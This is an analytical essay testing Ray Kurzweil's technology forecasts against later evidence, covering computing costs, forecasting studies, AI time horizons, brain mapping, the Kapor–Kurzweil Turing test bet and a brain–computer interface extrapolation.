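Nordmann had another explanation for the smoothness of the chip data, which is that Moore's law is an industry roadmap. Chip makers, their suppliers and their customers planned around the same schedule, which helped make the prediction come true. Kurzweil quoted a version of this view from Randy Isaac, an IBM research head, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil replied that computing was getting cheaper decades before there were integrated circuits or a plan for them.

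That is a fair answer about computing, and a plan also can't succeed unless the physics allows it. But if a coordinated industry with enormous sales helped keep the chip trend steady, we should expect less steady progress in fields without one. Nanorobotics was such a field, with no nanorobot sales to fund the next generation.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a different criticism in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, because moving ten years along it only multiplies every value by a constant. So an observer at any date sees a nearly flat past and a nearly vertical future, and the "knee" where the curve bends always seems to be just ahead. The shape of the curve alone therefore gives no reason to single out 2045 or any other year.

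In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) largely accepted this, agreeing that the growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a single point. He answered that the level the curve has reached is what matters. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, but growth from 10 million to 80 million changed ordinary life. The singularity's predicted date therefore depends on a threshold from outside the curve, such as an estimate of the brain's computing capacity, and is only as reliable as that estimate.

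Kurzweil also makes a large concession in his reply. A blogger had mocked the idea of ever-faster change by extending one of Kurzweil's charts, which had logarithmic scales on both axes. Kurzweil called the extension invalid and said that forecasters may extend only charts with a linear time axis and a logarithmic scale on the other. Even then, he wrote, "you have to make sure" that the paradigms supporting the growth are available and won't saturate. So by his own rule, a forecaster also has to name the devices that could continue the trend and argue that they will work, which is much of what the critics had been asking for.

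The engineer Dan Luu, who has also graded Kurzweil's predictions, criticizes how Kurzweil fits his curve. Luu says Kurzweil took a set of points from the era of silicon chips, added one very old point from before it, and drew what looks like a cubic curve through them. The old point pulls the curve down in the distant past, which forces it upwards in the future. Luu also recalls that chips seemed to be accelerating around 2000 because companies were racing to beat the industry's roadmap, which followed Moore's law. Engineers didn't expect that burst of faster progress to last.

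The criticism about the old data point doesn't apply to the main chart in the 2001 essay, which has 49 machines spread over the century. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) also cites independent support for that longer acceleration, from two studies that found computers improving faster than exponentially over long periods. Luu's point about mechanism is harder to answer, because Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and the warning was in the details of the chips. For decades, smaller transistors had also run faster without using more power for their area, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. Luu says that engineers around 2000 so widely expected this to end soon that undergraduates learned about it in class.

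### Computing per dollar since the forecast

Kurzweil published the formula for his curve, so we can check it against a later product. It gives the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy in any year:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The formula implies that the doubling time was 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, and should have been about eleven months in 2025. It gives 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for 2025.

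Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,100 in 2001 dollars. Nvidia rates the card at about 105 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, and about 3,350 trillion on 4-bit numbers if it can skip many of the zeros. Arithmetic on 4-bit numbers is very coarse, but neural networks can tolerate it.

| Type of arithmetic | Operations per second for $1,000 (2001 money) | Shortfall against the curve | When the curve passed this level |
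|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 3 × 10¹⁵ | About 16-fold | 2021 |
| 32-bit | 10¹⁴ | About 500-fold | 2016 |

Kurzweil would choose the first row, and he has some reason to, because his projections after 2000 assumed the simple calculations of neural networks. On that measure, the price of computing was about four years behind schedule after 24 years. Very few forecasts made in 2001 did as well, though the lag would be longer if the cost of the rest of the computer were included.

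The rate of progress looks worse than the level. The previous card in the series, the RTX 4090 of October 2022, cost $1,599 and performed about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which is almost exactly as many per dollar as its successor. Kurzweil's curve called for a more than fivefold gain between the two cards. Nvidia's headline rating per dollar did double, but the older rating was for 8-bit numbers and the newer one for 4-bit numbers. Designers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice more, so that source of improvement is an S-curve already near its limit. Two cards from one company are limited evidence, and a launch price reflects demand as well as manufacturing cost. Even so, they fit Luu's account better than a double exponential, and if growth stays slower than the curve requires, the delay will lengthen every year.

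### Tests on dozens of technologies

Computing is only one case, and Kurzweil picked it, but other researchers have tested extrapolation on whatever technologies they could find records for. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

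One rule tested was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. It ties cost to the total number of units ever produced. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Information technologies improved faster than the rest but followed the same kind of curve. This supports Kurzweil's belief that progress is regular enough to forecast, and extends it well beyond computers.

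The two rules nearly tie because total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If production grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−mt), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. The data therefore can't easily separate the two. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two rules' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. The choice still matters to a forecaster, because Moore's law makes progress depend on time, while Wright's makes it depend on production. Under Wright's law, progress slows if sales stop growing.

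Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's change is a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, a forecast made τ years ahead from m past yearly changes has an expected squared error that grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five past changes, the sum is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error roughly triples. The real errors were larger than this version predicts, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula to match, then checked it on more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to twenty years. The error sizes agreed well with the formula, although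 there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast beyond about eleven years.

They applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Continuing the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95% band, calculated from their parameters, of about $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. So the price will probably fall over that period, but the 2030 forecast could be off by a factor of nearly eight in either direction.

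Kurzweil's horizon was much longer. For transistor costs, one of the longest and fastest-improving series in the study, the same formula gives a forecast from 2001 to 2045 a 95% band that stretches about 600-fold in each direction. That equals 13 years of progress at the series' average pace. The calculation is only a rough guide because it goes well beyond the twenty years that Farmer and Lafond tested, but it suggests that even a sound extrapolation of hardware couldn't distinguish 2045 from years up to a decade earlier or later.

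All these studies chose technologies that already had a track record, and for Kurzweil that limit matters more than the width of the bands. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of prices and production figures for each technology, so they could include only products that somebody was already making. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Dropping them makes sense for testing how well an improving trend persists, but someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know in advance whether its costs will fall like the transistor's or rise like nuclear electricity's.

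The method can't be used for a nanorobot, which has no first price and no past rate of change. Kurzweil has to extend a trend in something else, such as the size of components, and then argue that the device will follow. The tests don't support that second step. Similarly, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's *Technology Review* forecast breakthrough technologies poorly. It suggests instead watching how new technologies become economically feasible, with rapidly improving components such as integrated circuits as the model.

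### The length of tasks that AI can do

AI forecasters now have a trend of their own, based on the "time horizon" of AI systems. METR, a non-profit that tests these systems, measures each one's horizon as the length of task it has even odds of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a system with a five-hour horizon has even odds of completing work that would take a person five hours, not that it can work alone for that long.

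The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the same series. The last column of this table uses each one to project the horizon two years ahead, starting from the 320 minutes of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5, the highest in that edition.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years later |
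|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | About 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | About 260 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | About 1,600 hours |

The first forecast is for tasks that take nearly two working weeks, and the last is for tasks that take most of a working year. The shrinking doubling times could reflect the accelerating returns Kurzweil describes, or equally a single jump in the growth rate around 2024, when AI companies began training models to reason at length before answering. If so, that jump gives no reason to expect the growth rate to rise again.

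Some of the difference also comes from how METR measures time horizons. It had just enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At the fastest of the three rates, that is only about a month of progress, far less than the effect of choosing a different starting year.

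Ge and colleagues questioned whether the growth was exponential. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its midpoint, after which growth slows, had already passed in June 2025. They explained this with the theorem about stacked S-curves. In their account, the basic models had levelled off and training in reasoning had then carried progress further, but that would level off too without another breakthrough. The S-curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential. However, it had an extra parameter, and they scored both curves on raw minutes, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithms. They acknowledged these problems and presented levelling off only as a plausible alternative.

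A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the newer data, one of them with a ceiling. All four matched the past data about equally well. With exponential growth, the horizon would reach a month of human work around September 2028. One of the accelerating curves put that date ten months earlier, and the curve with a ceiling almost never reached a month. A commenter objected that the earlier data, back to 2019, seemed to favour something close to a plain exponential. The author refitted the models with those data, and the four curves still scored about the same.

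The next model released after Ge and colleagues' analysis landed above their curve, which had predicted an early ceiling, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The same essay describes energy forecasters who, year after year, expected the growth of solar power to level out, while it kept growing at the same rate. Extending the slow 2019–2025 trend also proved too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She made her own software engineering forecasts in early 2026, and a month later she already thought them much too conservative.

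One model above the line is enough to reject that S-curve, but anyone can fit another with a higher limit. The new curve would match all the data so far, and again no one could tell it from an exponential until growth had visibly slowed.

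## Human-level AI by 2029: the brain-science objection and what happened

Even if the price of computing had followed Kurzweil's curve exactly, that would not show when the software for a human-level AI would be ready. He expected much of that software to come from reverse engineering the brain. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who later set up the Allen Institute for Brain Science, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for Allen, thought the forecast would fail at this step.

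### Three routes to the software

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, argued that running existing programs faster would never produce a human-level mind. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their case as a chain of premises, which comes down to this:

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as fast hardware.
2. People could get the software in three ways: by understanding the brain scientifically, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
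3. Each of these is unlikely to succeed by 2045.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since "from scratch" covers every method that doesn't start from the brain. The third has a gap, because at least one of three routes can be likely to work even if each is unlikely to. If each route had a 30% chance and the three were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Allen and Greaves's argument therefore holds only if each route was very unlikely to work or the routes shared an obstacle.

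Allen and Greaves named a shared obstacle, the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Each step towards understanding the brain then takes more work than the one before. Kurzweil's equations don't account for this possibility. Allen and Greaves didn't think the brake would last for ever, because the brain has a finite number of parts.

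They also said that brain science advances irregularly, so a chart can't predict its next discovery. Discoveries such as long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons, didn't come on a schedule, and they made neuroscientists revise ideas they had thought were settled.

Allen and Greaves had a separate reason to doubt that a scan would be enough to copy a brain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their analogy with birds. A programmer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy couldn't simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. Similarly, a map of every neuron wouldn't show how each one behaves.

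Allen and Greaves judged the prospects for building intelligence from scratch by AI's record. Programs in 2011 did one job well and failed outside it, so a chess program couldn't use its skill in another game. They suspected that researchers were working in the wrong order. Children learn about the world in general before they specialise, whereas AI researchers built specialised programs and hoped to combine them. The few attempts to start with general knowledge had achieved limited success.

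"The Singularity Isn't Near" concluded that at the end of the century "we will still be wondering if the singularity is near". AI Impacts objected that the article gave no measure of how fast brain science or AI was progressing, or of how far either had to go. Even slow progress could lead to human-level AI by 2029 if little work remained.

### Kurzweil's answer

A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying. He gave a fuller answer the next year in *How to Create a Mind*, where he first addressed the charge that his law of accelerating returns isn't a law of physics. He replied that nobody can predict where one molecule of a gas will go, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very precisely.

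A gas behaves predictably because no single molecule matters much. The gas analogy works for the price of computing, where hundreds of small improvements average out, but it works badly for the brain if Allen and Greaves were right that understanding it depends on a few large discoveries.

Kurzweil also denied that software lagged behind hardware. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but about a minute with those of 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms for about 43,000. But programmers in 1988 already knew how to solve this problem slowly, whereas nobody in 2011 had even a slow program for human-level intelligence.

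Kurzweil answered the complexity brake by comparing the brain to the pancreas. He argued that an engineer can build an artificial pancreas by understanding how one insulin-producing cell responds to sugar and then replicating that function many times, without modelling every part of every cell. He thought the brain was repetitive enough for the same approach, with a basic pattern-recognising module that recurs hundreds of millions of times in the cortex.

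Another defender, Cannon (2011), went further, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it at all. Kurzweil rejected this as a description of his plan. He wanted researchers to understand each type of neuron, learn how the modules connect, and use what they found to improve AI. His plan was therefore open to the complexity-brake objection, which Cannon's version would have avoided.

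Kurzweil's best historical example was the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its fifteen years, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome, and critics expected it to fail. But going from 1% to 100% takes fewer than seven doublings, and the project finished about seven years later. He called the critics' mistake "scientist's pessimism", meaning that people absorbed in the next step of their work can't imagine how far it will get after many more.

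The genome's length was known, so progress in sequencing it could be measured as a percentage, but nobody can say what percentage of the brain's workings scientists understand. P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, had already made this objection in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), during a separate quarrel with Kurzweil about how complicated the brain is. He wrote that Kurzweil claimed exponential growth in knowledge without a starting value, a target or a way to measure either.

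### Twenty-five million bytes

Kurzweil had tried to estimate that complexity from the genome. Its 3 billion or so base pairs take two bits each to record, or roughly 800 million bytes by his count. Much of this is repetition, so he thought it would compress to about 50 million bytes, and he assigned half of those to the brain. By this reckoning, the brain's design takes up about 25 million bytes, less than many commercial programs.

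He later used this figure against Allen and Greaves, who had written that evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would need

10¹⁴ × 37 bits ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is about 18 million times too large for the genome's share. Kurzweil concluded that the genome must contain rules for producing repeated structures, with learning supplying the rest. This part of the argument is sound.

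Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, rejected the idea that the genome contains the brain's design. Genes specify proteins, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells signal to one another and respond to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a small protein found in the brain, which Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists learned what RHEB does by changing it and watching what happened to other proteins, and they could not have worked this out from its sequence. Myers predicted that in 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete account of its functions. He was right, although DeepMind's AlphaFold began to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately that year.

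Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome, and that his timeline was two decades, not the one decade Myers reported. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) accepted the first correction, so the two men agreed that reading the genome would not be enough to reverse engineer a brain. But it found the forecast hard to test, because Kurzweil promised only the brain's "basic functions" and could claim success at almost any point.

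In his second post, Myers made a comparison with computers. The number of transistors in a processor doesn't limit how complicated its software can be, and a perfect copy of the processor doesn't include the software. If a small seed starts a process that keeps taking in information, the size of the seed doesn't limit how complicated the result can be.

Language models, the AI systems that learn to produce text, have since illustrated both points. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program of about 600 lines, can train a small one. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 810 billion bytes and were set by training on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A short design can therefore produce something that looks intelligent, as Kurzweil thought, but nearly all the complexity of the finished system comes from outside that design, as Myers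 thought.

Neither point helps much in predicting the date, because the length of a recipe is a poor guide to how long it takes to find. Einstein's equations for gravity fit on one line, but he needed about eight years to reach them.

### How far brain mapping has got

Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that researchers would have working models of every region of the human brain by the mid-2020s. So far, they have complete wiring diagrams for a worm and a fly.

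| Nervous system or sample | Published | Neurons or cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, complete | 1986 | 302 neurons | Several thousand |
| Adult female fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | About 139,000 neurons | About 50 million |
| Human cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2024 | About 57,000 cells | About 150 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2025 | More than 200,000 cells | About 500 million |

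*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex* (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024) describes the human sample, which was about a millionth of a brain and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of images. Scanning a whole brain the same way would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives.

Kurzweil reported in 2012 that microscopes could already resolve about four nanometres in dead tissue, enough to see individual connections. Resolution improved as he expected, but other steps held the work back. Researchers still had to slice the tissue, image it, trace every fibre and correct the errors, and then find out what the neurons do.

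Research on the worm supports Allen and Greaves. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years, and no simulation reproduces everything the animal does, including how it learns. Research on the fly gives Cannon some support. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain with simple, nearly identical neurons, using little more than its wiring and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits those it connects to. The model still identified neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of its predictions. It left out hormones, learning and the fly's internal state, so it was some way from a copy of a fly's mind.

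In late 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues announced a larger simulation, of an entire mouse cortex with about nine million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from data pooled across many animals, so it doesn't copy any particular mouse.

Kurzweil wasn't alone in expecting more. A commenter defending him on Myers's post cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who thought a whole human brain could be simulated within ten years. Markram later launched the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and ended without such a simulation. In this case, the complexity brake, or something very like it, described the following decade much better than the law of accelerating returns did.

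### Neural networks came first

AI nevertheless improved greatly, by the route Allen and Greaves had called building from scratch. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training on two gaming graphics cards. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, and a computer trains it by adjusting the strengths of the connections, example by example, to improve the outputs. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that made it practical to train on huge amounts of text. AI companies then built larger transformers and trained them to predict the next token in a text.

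Language models reversed the order of work that Allen and Greaves had criticised. A model first learns general knowledge from a large share of the internet, and its developers specialise it afterwards. Allen and Greaves had correctly identified why AI was stuck, but they took the failure of early attempts as evidence about later ones.

The engineers didn't need to understand what they were making, so the complexity brake didn't stop this work. They chose the architecture, the data and the training method, and training set the connection strengths. Researchers are still trying to work out how the resulting networks work. Cannon's claim that understanding is unnecessary turned out to be true of these networks, although he wasn't discussing them.

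Kurzweil can fairly say that brain science influenced AI. The first artificial neurons, in the 1940s, were simplified versions of real ones, and studies of the visual cortex inspired the layout of the networks used for images. But these ideas were decades old when he wrote, so they did not come from the yearly doubling in scanning resolution on which he based his timetable. In 2012 he favoured a hierarchy of statistical models called hidden Markov models, which neural networks soon replaced even in speech recognition, his own field.

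Kurzweil was wrong about how the brain would help, but he came closer to how AI actually developed when he defended Watson, the IBM program that had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Allen and Greaves had dismissed it as another narrow system. Kurzweil answered that its main strength was having acquired most of its knowledge by reading documents such as Wikipedia, and he was right that a machine could learn a great deal this way.

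### Did the trend foresee it?

Kurzweil's defenders can say that he trusted the trend in computing, that abundant computing did produce the AI, and that the method was always a detail. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* defends this reasoning with an imaginary debate from before the first aeroplane. One character says that flight depends mainly on the power and weight of engines, and that once an engine delivers more power for its weight than a bird's muscles, inventors will work out the details within a few years. The other replies that nobody knows which variables matter. The first character turned out to be right, and no one had to simulate a bird. The essay suggests that the equivalent threshold for AI is enough computing to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

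Kurzweil's own numbers can test this. He put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so thirty years of thinking comes to

2 × 10¹⁶ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations.

Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, about twice as many. Language models became good at conversation and professional work at roughly the time when companies could afford as much computing as a brain does during a human upbringing, by an estimate that Kurzweil published in 2001. Using the low end of his estimates for the brain, 10¹⁴ calculations per second, lowers the threshold 200-fold. Developers passed that lower threshold around 2020, so the date changes by only a few years, as he said it would.

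This match is the best evidence that Kurzweil foresaw something real, but it could easily be a coincidence. A calculation in a neuron and a multiplication in a chip aren't the same unit, and I chose thirty years when any number between five and fifty would have been defensible.

The other explanation is that the date looks good for reasons Kurzweil didn't give. Computing per dollar fell behind his curve, as the graphics cards in the previous section showed, and training runs grew mainly because companies spent far more on them. The internet also provided trillions of words of free training text, many thousands of times more than any child hears, and the same computers would have been much less useful without it. Kurzweil didn't mention the extra spending or the text as a condition in his argument for 2029.

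Kurzweil also predicted intermediate steps. The hardware arrived roughly when he said it would, but the detailed models of brain regions, which he had presented as the source of the software, did not. In terms of the earlier calculation about forecasts with several steps, one step failed and an alternative replaced it. Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, we would therefore hesitate to call his timetable accurate.

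I think Kurzweil's defenders have the better case on hardware and his critics have the better case on everything else. He had good reason to expect that cheap computing would make old ideas work, which most of his contemporaries underestimated. He had much weaker grounds for choosing 2029 over 2020 or 2045, because the date depended on how long the software would take, and he was wrong about where that software would come from.

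### Passing for human in conversation

Whether the forecast comes true depends on what counts as human-level AI. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, expected machines to match the "range and subtlety" of human intelligence within 25 years. He has long used the Turing test to check this, and he has bet money that a machine will pass it.

In 2002 Kurzweil made a bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records Kapor's prediction that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that people are bodily creatures whose experience and emotions shape everything they say, and that a skilled questioner would expose a machine that had only read about such things.

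The two men agreed detailed rules, which Kurzweil published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so a full trial takes 24 hours of conversation, as *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* notes when quoting the format. The computer has to meet two conditions:

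- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates by how human they seem, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The second condition is strict enough that a perfect imitation could fail a single trial by bad luck, although the rules allow more than one trial. A machine that nobody could tell from the three people would finish in the top two of four about half the time, or slightly more often because of ties.

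The best-known experiment so far used a much easier format. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. If the two were indistinguishable, interrogators would choose the AI system as the person 50% of the time.

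| System | How often interrogators judged it to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B), told to adopt a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B), no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona of a young, rather introverted person who used slang, interrogators judged it human more often than they did the actual people. Without the persona, they usually identified it as the machine. The experiment therefore tested the model's ability to play a part as well as its knowledge. Many interrogators made small talk, which suits a model trained on millions of casual conversations. A determined judge with two hours could set a long problem, return to an earlier answer or try to make the machine drop its role.

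This result fulfils the loosest version of Kurzweil's forecast four years early but doesn't settle the bet. Kurzweil has been strict about such claims. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot to show how poor it was, and said he expected a long period of doubtful claims.

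The bet remains open until the end of 2029. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, together gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). The remaining doubt is partly about whether anyone will organise the trial in time.

### The 2029 date in October 2026

Recent test results have moved quickly in Kurzweil's favour. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored about 0.5% in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included memory features designed by OpenAI, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

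AI performance in mathematics has jumped similarly. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. METR's time horizons, discussed earlier, are also now so long that its current tasks can no longer measure the best models reliably.

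Whether AI can do open-ended work is less settled. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and the agents used an older model than Astra, but they suggest that agents are better at solving a problem someone has set than at judging what would count as a good answer.

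The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for decades that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data, disputes that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Expansión* reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI either. Marcus's side could cite the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, since the same model did far better once engineers had given it the right support. A defender of the AGI claim could answer that people also do better with aids such as a notebook.

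*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) poses a larger challenge to Kurzweil. In April and May, the institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on forecasting questions. The median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

Both dates assume that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median probability for that was 80%, and their median date if it happens is 2050, so the two medians together imply a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, that AGI arrives by 2050. The definition is also demanding, because the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The survey came before the September results, and the institute thinks its median expert has been underestimating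 progress.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | AI matches human intelligence | 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: harder tests, including physical assembly by a robot | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
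| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain much of the spread in forecasts, but not the disagreement between Kurzweil and the institute's panel. His strictest definition, an AI that can do everything any human can do, is at least as demanding as the panel's, yet he expects such an AI about twenty years sooner than the panel does.

The forecast has already come true if the test is a conversation of a few minutes. It is more likely than not to come true under the rules of the bet, provided that someone runs the test. The strictest version would require AI to match the best people at research judgement, long projects and physical work within about three years. Progress in 2026 makes that version harder to dismiss than it was when Allen and Greaves wrote, but success on tests with clear answers is weak evidence that AI will match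 people in those areas by 2029.

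## Brain–computer communication: an extrapolation checked against results

Kurzweil's 2029 date can't be checked yet, but a forecast about brain–computer interfaces came due in 2020. These interfaces turn electrical activity in the brain into commands for a computer, so that a paralysed person can type or speak. The forecast comes from the unpublished draft minutes of a 2006 workshop, not from Kurzweil, and Nordmann, a critic, singled it out as a typical bad extrapolation. Checking it therefore tests a way of arguing rather than anyone's overall record.

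According to the minutes Nordmann quotes, people could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. The minutes describe 40 bits a minute as far too slow for effective communication, but suggest that with "a similar rate of progress" the speed of natural speech might be possible by 2020. Nordmann concedes that the minutes don't claim the extrapolation will hold. He objects that they don't question it either, and that readers used to Moore's law will take "if present trends continue" as a promise, which is the foreshortening he complains of elsewhere.

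### Two measurements and three curves

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, equates 40 bits with five letters, or 8 bits a letter, which is how computers usually store plain text. At that rate, the patients of 2002 needed four minutes for each letter. If people speak at 150 words a minute, and a word takes six characters including the space, speech comes to

150 × 6 × 8 = 7,200 bits per minute.

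"A similar rate of progress" could mean the same number of extra bits each year or the same percentage increase. The table compares both with the growth needed to meet the 2020 date.

| Assumption | Growth after 2006 | Bits per minute in 2020 | Reaches the speed of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 9.5 more bits per minute each year | 173 | About 2760 |
| Constant exponential | Doubles every 11 months | 1.4 million | About 2013 |
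| Growth needed for the forecast | Doubles every 1.9 years | 7,200 | 2020 |

Neither extrapolation leads to the 2020 date given in the minutes. With linear growth, patients in that year would communicate fewer than four words a minute, while with exponential growth they would send about 30,000, or 200 times the rate of speech. The doubling time needed to arrive at 2020 falls within the 18 to 24 months that Nordmann gives for Moore's law. Whoever wrote the minutes may have assumed that brain–computer communication would improve as fast as computer chips, as Nordmann suspected, though the match could be a coincidence.

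The choice of unit hardly affects this. Counting each symbol as about 4.75 bits (one choice out of 27, the alphabet and a space) rather than 8 would lengthen the required doubling time only to 2.1 years. A small error in the first measurement matters much more. If the 2002 figure had been 4 bits instead of 2, the exponential forecast for 2020 would drop from 1.4 million to about 126,000, while the linear forecast would barely change.

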